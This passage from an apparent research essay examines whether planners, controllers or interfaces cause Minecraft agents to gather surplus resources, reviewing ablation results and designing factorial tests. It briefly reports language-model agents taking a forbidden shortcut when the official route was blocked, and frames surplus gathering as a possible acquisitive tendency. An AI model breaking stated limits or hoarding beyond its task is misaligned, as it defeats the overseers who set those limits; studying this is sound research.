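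But the threshold counts from the starting inventory, so a target of three logs means three more than the agent already has. This may train the controller to gather more regardless of what it already has, which is reasonable only if something else decides whether more is needed. In HiSTEVE, a program around the two networks decides this, so the safeguard against surplus is outside the part that received the reward. If a task needs ten logs and one short run produces four, the program records that six are still missing and starts another run.

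### Whether joint training could reduce surplus

Joint training may also stop agents from gathering more than they need. Separately trained parts might gather too much because the controller responds incorrectly to the planner's instructions, or because the planner requests spares to make up for an unreliable controller. If either is the cause, training them together should help. None of these papers measures surplus, so the evidence is indirect.

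In the most relevant comparison, from *Optimus-3*, agents received random starting materials and had to make an item based on what they had. Optimus-3 succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 16% for Optimus-2 and 11% for JARVIS-1, with 20 attempts at each of five tasks. In an illustrated attempt at a diamond sword, JARVIS-1 misread its inventory, planned wooden and stone pickaxes it didn't need, and made the wrong item. The paper attributes the wrong item to a gap between JARVIS-1's planning and its actions.

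This resembles a real test for surplus, because the agents already had some of what they needed. But it is one example, chosen to show the new agent's advantage. JARVIS-1 normally receives its inventory as text from the game, so an error in reading the screen may be due more to the conditions of the comparison than to separate training.

Optimus-3's training also improves reflection, which can end a subgoal. The agent judged 66% of 64 test cases correctly, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Fewer subgoals should therefore run too long, although the agent still misjudges about a third of cases.

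TaskFrame measures the benefit of a better fit between planner and controller more directly. The controller scored 0.24 out of 1 at predicting players' key presses when it received the planner's subgoals as text, 0.27 with jointly trained embeddings, and 0.29 with subgoals written by human annotators. The scores for mouse buttons were 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52. Joint training closed more than half of the gap between the planner's text subgoals and the human-written ones. But the scores only measure how well the controller predicted players' actions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less gathering.

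Merging the planner and controller completely has mixed results. With commands that specify an object and its position, OpenHA's version with separate networks succeeded in 37.1% of the movement and mining tasks. The merged version did worse, succeeding in 30.1% according to one of the paper's tables and 24.9% according to another. It was also slower, at 1.2 frames a second instead of 5.6.

A planner and controller can also work better together without joint training. Tang and colleagues kept HiSTEVE's planner and controller unchanged and compared two ways of managing them on long tasks. The agent reached 10.7% of its final goals when each subgoal had a fixed time limit, and 25.0% when the system used a detector for finished subgoals, a check of the result and a record of progress. The detector is a small network that reads the controller's internal state. In a separate test, it missed 13.5%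 of completed subgoals, compared with 23.9% for GPT-5.5. After a miss, the controller continues until a later check catches the completion or the time limit runs out.

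## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

A swap test replaces one part of a hybrid agent, keeps the others fixed and measures the change in surplus. Developers of Minecraft agents have often swapped parts this way, but their aim was to find out which version completes the most tasks. The studies below report success rates, and some count the items a controller collects, but none measures surplus. They still show how to run a swap test and what can go wrong.

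### Published swaps

Wang and colleagues ran JARVIS-1 with four different language models in at least 20 worlds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had nearly the same success rates. The open model LLaMA2 70B did much worse, especially on long tasks, while a smaller LLaMA2 with extra training on Minecraft text roughly matched ChatGPT. Knowledge of the game evidently mattered more than the model's size. But each version practised before the test and filled its memory with its own plans, so changing the language model also changed the examples it read. Wang and colleagues mention excess only in noting that the reward-trained VPT crafted unnecessary items late in long runs, and they give no counts.

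The planner swap in Optimus-1 has a similar problem. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with two open models, but the model that writes the plans also decides when a subgoal is complete, so the swap changed part of the interface as well as the planner.

They also removed components of Optimus-1 and ran it on 18 tasks. Their results cover every combination of the recipe graph, which the planner reads, and the stored experience, which the reflector reads:

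| | Iron tasks | Diamond tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Stored experience only | 24.2% | 1.9% |
| Recipe graph only | 38.3% | 2.4% |
| Both | 53.3% | 9.6% |

On diamond tasks, the recipe graph added 1.3 percentage points without stored experience and 7.7 when the reflector had stored experience to use. A component's effect on surplus could similarly depend on the other components.

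For Optimus-2, Li and colleagues combined two planners with several controllers and ran each task at least 30 times:

| Planner | Controller | Torch | Rail | Diamond pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V | STEVE-1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-4V | GOAP | 71% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4V | STEVE-1 | 66% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4V | GOAP | 75% | 47% | 16% |

Replacing the STEVE-1 controller with GOAP raised success on the rail task by 37 to 39 points, while changing the planner raised it by 8 to 10. These runs cannot show whether the planner causes a surplus, because both planners took their quantities from the same recipe graph. Swapping planners can test this only if the two planners request different amounts.

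Another comparison in the same paper makes the controller look less important. With GPT-4V planning on its own, the agent succeeded in 0% of iron tasks using STEVE-1 and 12% using GOAP. With the full Optimus planner and its memory, it succeeded in 46% and 53%. The full planner and memory therefore added at least 41 points, while switching from STEVE-1 to GOAP added at most 12. The size of each effect depends on what the part is compared with, so the planner does not always matter more than the controller in these agents.

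Li and colleagues also replaced the part of GOAP that came from VPT with a small new network and counted the items the agent collected. Its two-minute total for logs fell by 52%, from 15.0 to 7.2. Seeds fell by 49%, dirt by 46% and stone by 40%, so VPT seems to contribute general skill rather than a habit specific to wood.

*MrSteve* adds a memory of places and events to STEVE-1. When asked for wool, the agent checks whether it has already seen a sheep. If it has, it walks back to that spot, and STEVE-1 then collects the wool. The test used sequences of three tasks in which the last repeated the first, with 100 episodes per agent and a limit of ten minutes. MrSteve completed the repeated task much faster the second time, while STEVE-1 took about as long or longer. In runs of about seven hours with random requests, MrSteve completed more than 80 tasks and STEVE-1 fewer than 50.

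Each task in these tests ended as soon as the requested item appeared in the inventory, so the agent had little chance to gather a surplus. The seven-hour runs would still be worth checking for one. An inventory record would show whether the agent picked up logs while it was supposed to be looking for sheep.

The same paper compares two exploration methods whose components can be swapped unusually cleanly, because they have the same inputs and outputs. In each method, one component chooses a destination and another walks there. MrSteve's pair covered 84% of a map. Coverage fell to 32% with the other method's walking component, 30% with its choosing component, and 16% with both. The better walking component raised coverage by about 53 points with the better chooser, but only about 13 with the worse one.

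Robotics has a larger study of this kind. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, changed one component at a time in a simulated two-armed robot and ran 200 trials of each task. These are their success rates on long tasks, with standard errors of about 1.5 points or less:

| Component | Version | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning | 47.0% |
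| Planner | Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning | 52.4% |
| Controller | 1 billion parameters | 41.3% |
| Controller | 3 billion parameters | 52.4% |
| Stop condition | Planner estimates the time needed | 43.5% |
| Stop condition | Every 8 seconds | 52.4% |
| Stop condition | Success detector | 57.4% |

Hu and colleagues also introduced deliberate errors into the success detector. The success rate fell sharply as the detector marked more unfinished subgoals as complete, while missing completed subgoals had only a moderate effect. In Minecraft, a missed completion is the error that produces surplus, so this result supports the idea that developers who look only at success rates will tolerate stop conditions that fire late. However, they made each error independent of the last, so the next check usually caught a missed completion. A real detector might miss the same one many times in a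 row.

### Testing every combination

Changing one component at a time shows its effect only in combination with the other components used. A fuller test is to run every combination, which requires eight agents for two planners, two controllers and two interfaces.

The numbers in this example are invented. The task requires three logs, and the agent starts with none. One planner requests three logs and the other requests ten. In the time allowed, the fast controller can gather 12 logs and the slow one can gather six. One interface runs the subgoal for the full time, and the other stops it as soon as the agent has the requested number of logs.

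| Interface | Logs ordered | Controller | Logs gathered | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time | 3 | Fast | 12 | 9 |
| Full time | 3 | Slow | 6 | 3 |
| Full time | 10 | Fast | 12 | 9 |
| Full time | 10 | Slow | 6 | 3 |
| Stops at the order | 3 | Fast | 3 | 0 |
| Stops at the order | 3 | Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Stops at the order | 10 | Fast | 10 | 7 |
| Stops at the order | 10 | Slow | 6 | 3 |

A component's average effect is the difference between the mean surplus of the four agents with one version and the mean of the four with the other:

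| Component | Higher mean | Lower mean | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 5.5 (orders 10) | 3.0 (orders 3) | 2.5 logs |
| Controller | 6.25 (fast) | 2.25 (slow) | 4 logs |
| Interface | 6.0 (full time) | 2.5 (stops at the order) | 3.5 logs |

The planner's average effect of 2.5 logs is misleading because it combines different results from the two interfaces. A larger order adds five logs on average when the interface stops once the order is filled, but makes no difference when the interface runs for the full time, because nothing checks the order's size.

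The averages also can't be read as each part's share of the surplus, because they add up to ten logs and no agent has a surplus of more than nine. The agent with the large order, the fast controller and the full-time interface has nine surplus logs. Correcting the order alone removes none of them, and only making the interface stop once the order is filled removes two. Making both changes removes all nine. Seven of the logs therefore disappear only when the planner and the interface change together, and assigning them to either one would be arbitrary.

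The Shapley value, from game theory, makes the shares add up by averaging how much each component adds over every sequence in which the components could be changed. For the move from the agent with a small order, slow controller and stopping interface to the one with nine surplus logs, it assigns $2\tfrac{1}{6}$ logs to the planner, $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ to the controller and $3\tfrac{1}{6}$ to the interface. But correcting the order would not remove the roughly two logs assigned to the planner, and the shares would change if the slow controller were a little slower. The table of eight agents is more useful to a developer because it shows which changes would remove the surplus.

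Changing the controller has the largest average effect, but only because one controller is faster. Neither gathers anything after its subgoal ends, and both have a surplus of zero with the small order and the stopping interface. With twice as much time, the slow controller could also gather 12 logs, and the difference between the controllers would disappear in every combination. Any comparison of GOAP with STEVE-1 needs a similar adjustment because GOAP collects wood faster.

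Real components are harder to separate. STEVE-1 takes a goal embedding and GOAP takes text, so swapping one for the other also changes the encoding, which is part of the interface. Researchers can at least keep the wording and the stop condition the same. The planner is easier to control, because they can write the plan by hand and change only the number of logs in it.

### Conditions that would reveal a tendency

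The eight agents show what produces a surplus in an ordinary task, but not whether any component has an acquisitive tendency. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agents in situations where extra wood is worthless or harmful:

- The agent starts with all the materials for a wooden pickaxe, so it has no need for logs.
- The task has no use for wood. In *MrSteve*, for example, the agent receives an empty bucket before it has to get milk.
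- Gathering has a cost. Each log might shorten the time limit, or the trees might stand beside lava.
- The instructions set an explicit limit, such as "take no more than three logs".

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built their tests of language-model agents on the same principle. A small follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests that an explicit limit can have a large effect. When the official route was blocked, the models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18.

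In those tests, the model that read the reminder also chose the actions. In a hybrid agent, the planner reads the limit, but a controller like STEVE-1 may never receive it, so it would make sense to test the limit both as a sentence in the task and as a rule the interface enforces.

The component being tested must also be able to detect the penalty. If each log takes ten seconds off the clock, a planner can read that rule but a controller that only sees the screen can't, so if the controller keeps chopping, we shouldn't conclude that it would gather wood whatever the penalty. Visible lava is a fairer test, though a controller trained to imitate recorded players may avoid only the dangers those players avoided.

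If the items are supplied in advance, a good planner will leave out the wood subgoal because the inventory already contains planks, so the controller may never go near a tree. Giving the controller a wood subgoal anyway wouldn't help, because chopping would then only show that it follows its subgoals. A better test would place the agent beside a tree and give the controller a different subgoal, such as mining stone.

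The four explanations predict different results. Each column below assumes that one explanation is entirely right and that the other components work well. For the planner and controller, it assumes a real tendency to gather too much:

| Condition | Planner | Controller | Interface | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items supplied at the start | The plan still orders wood | The agent chops during other subgoals | No chopping, because the plan omits wood | No chopping |
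| Items useless for the task | The plan adds wood | The agent chops when it comes across trees | No chopping, because the plan omits wood | No chopping |
| Gathering costs time or safety | Orders stay too large despite the stated cost | Extra chopping continues despite visible danger | The surplus stays the same until the stop condition changes | The agent gathers only what is worth the cost |
| Explicit limit | Orders exceed the limit | Orders respect the limit, but the agent chops during other subgoals | Orders respect the limit, but the subgoal runs past it | The agent respects the limit if the task allows it |

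The useless-items condition can also distinguish a planner that tends to request too much from one with a faulty recipe table. A table that lists nine logs for a diamond pickaxe will inflate the request for that pickaxe, but it should not cause the planner to add wood to a request for milk.

The explicit limit separates the interface explanation from the task explanation, whereas both predict no chopping when the items are supplied or made useless. If the plan specifies three logs and the agent ends up with 12, adding an exact inventory check should remove the surplus. If the agent keeps chopping after the check has ended the wood subgoal, the controller becomes the better explanation.

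### What to record

The final inventory is not enough to tell these outcomes apart. Researchers would also need the text and quantity of every subgoal, the time and reason each one ended, and every item the agent picked up, dropped, crafted or lost. They could then divide the log surplus into three terms:

$$\text{surplus} = \underbrace{(Q-R)}_{\text{ordered beyond the need}} + \underbrace{(G-Q)}_{\text{gathered beyond the order}} + \underbrace{H}_{\text{gathered during other subgoals}}$$

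$R$ is the number of logs the task requires given the starting inventory, $Q$ is the number ordered, $G$ is the number gathered during the wood subgoal and $H$ is the number gathered at other times. The last term is the most direct sign of a controller habit, because nobody ordered those logs. Some may be accidental, for instance if the agent had to cut through a tree to get somewhere, so the recordings should show whether it went out of its way to collect them.

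This division shows when the surplus appeared, but not what would remove it. For the invented agent with the large order, the fast controller and the full-time interface, the terms are 7, 2 and 0. Correcting the order would change the first term to 0 and the second to 9, leaving the surplus unchanged. The swaps are therefore still needed alongside the records.

Automatic scoring also needs some checking by eye. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases they had counted as shortcuts, and the recordings supported that description in 83.

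### How many episodes

Minecraft worlds vary so much that a few episodes per agent would prove little. Suppose the log surplus has a standard deviation of $s$ between episodes, and each of the eight agents plays $n$ episodes. The standard errors are then

$$\text{SE}(\text{average effect}) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(\text{difference between two effects}) = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

The "difference between two effects" is, for example, the planner's effect with the stopping interface minus its effect with the full-time interface. Its standard error is twice that of an average effect, so showing that two components interact takes more data. If, for illustration, the standard deviation were four logs and each agent played 30 episodes, the 95% margins would be about one log for an average effect and two for the difference. Those margins are small enough to detect the five-log difference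 in the example, but not an average effect of half a log.

Running the ordinary task and the four special conditions would take 1,200 episodes, or 60 hours of play if each lasts three minutes. *MrSteve* reports about 12 hours on one GPU for 500,000 game steps. At that speed, the whole experiment would take roughly 100 GPU-hours plus the planner's computing time, which is modest compared with the computing time needed to train a controller.

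Using the same set of worlds for every agent would reduce noise, since one agent wouldn't start in a forest while another started in a desert. The results should also include the full distribution of surpluses. Over 30 episodes, a mean of one extra log could come from one extra log in every episode or 30 in a single episode, and only the second pattern suggests a rare failure. If a behaviour never appears in 30 episodes, its true rate could still be as high as 10%, and it takes about 300 episodes without the behaviour to lower that limit to 1%.

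An agent that fails by dying after one minute has little time to build up a surplus, so a component that helps it survive could appear to make it gather too much. Reporting the surplus for all episodes and separately for successful ones would make this easier to spot.

More episodes can't make up for too few tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models, with a 95% interval of 5.2 to 26.6 points after allowing for differences between tasks. The interval was wide despite 1,680 runs because there were only seven tasks, and three accounted for 85% of the shortcuts. Similarly, a thousand attempts at making a wooden pickaxe would be weak evidence about how an agent goes about getting a diamond.

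### Agents without separate parts

For jointly trained agents, researchers can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved at different points in training. To test whether a reward stage teaches an agent to gather too much, they would run the checkpoints from before and after that stage in the same worlds, with the same prompts and stop conditions. Any excess gathering by the earlier checkpoint must come from something before the reward stage, such as the recordings the agent imitated.

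The copy from after the reward stage will probably also be faster, so, like the fast controller in the example, it may collect more wood in the ordinary task. The conditions with supplied or useless items are more revealing, because greater speed wouldn't fully explain why an agent started chopping unneeded trees only after the reward stage. A third copy, trained for just as long without the reward, would show whether any extra training has the same effect.

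Hu and colleagues show that a single training stage can change an agent substantially, although their stages used demonstrations instead of rewards. Extra training in the simulator lowered one controller's success rate from 63% to 55% on short tasks and from 41% to 7.5% on long ones, which they attribute to a weaker ability to follow instructions. In a separate experiment, they trained another controller on a single instruction, and the whole system's success rate fell from 73% to 32%. Checkpoint comparisons should therefore include complete tasks, because a stage that has little effect in short tests can have a large one when a planner directs the controller.

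Some of these experiments would not require running Minecraft. The papers on Optimus-3 and TaskFrame both report how accurate the plans were before and after a reward stage. Where those plans specify quantities, adding up the logs they call for and comparing the totals with the correct recipes would show whether the reward had increased the amounts ordered.

*Optimus-3* would also allow something close to a swap, because planning and action have separate weights. Researchers could put the planning weights from before the reward stage into the finished agent. If its surplus fell, the rewarded plans would be responsible. This test would be less reliable in an agent like TaskFrame, where planner and controller communicate through vectors they learned together. An old planner's vectors might not fit the new controller, and the agent could gather less wood just because of that mismatch.

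When a single model writes a command before each action, as in OpenHA, researchers can edit the command. Once the agent has enough logs, they could replace a command to mine another log with a command to open the crafting menu. If the agent opens the menu, its commands were causing the extra gathering. If it keeps hitting the tree, the cause is how it chooses actions, and correcting its commands would not be enough.
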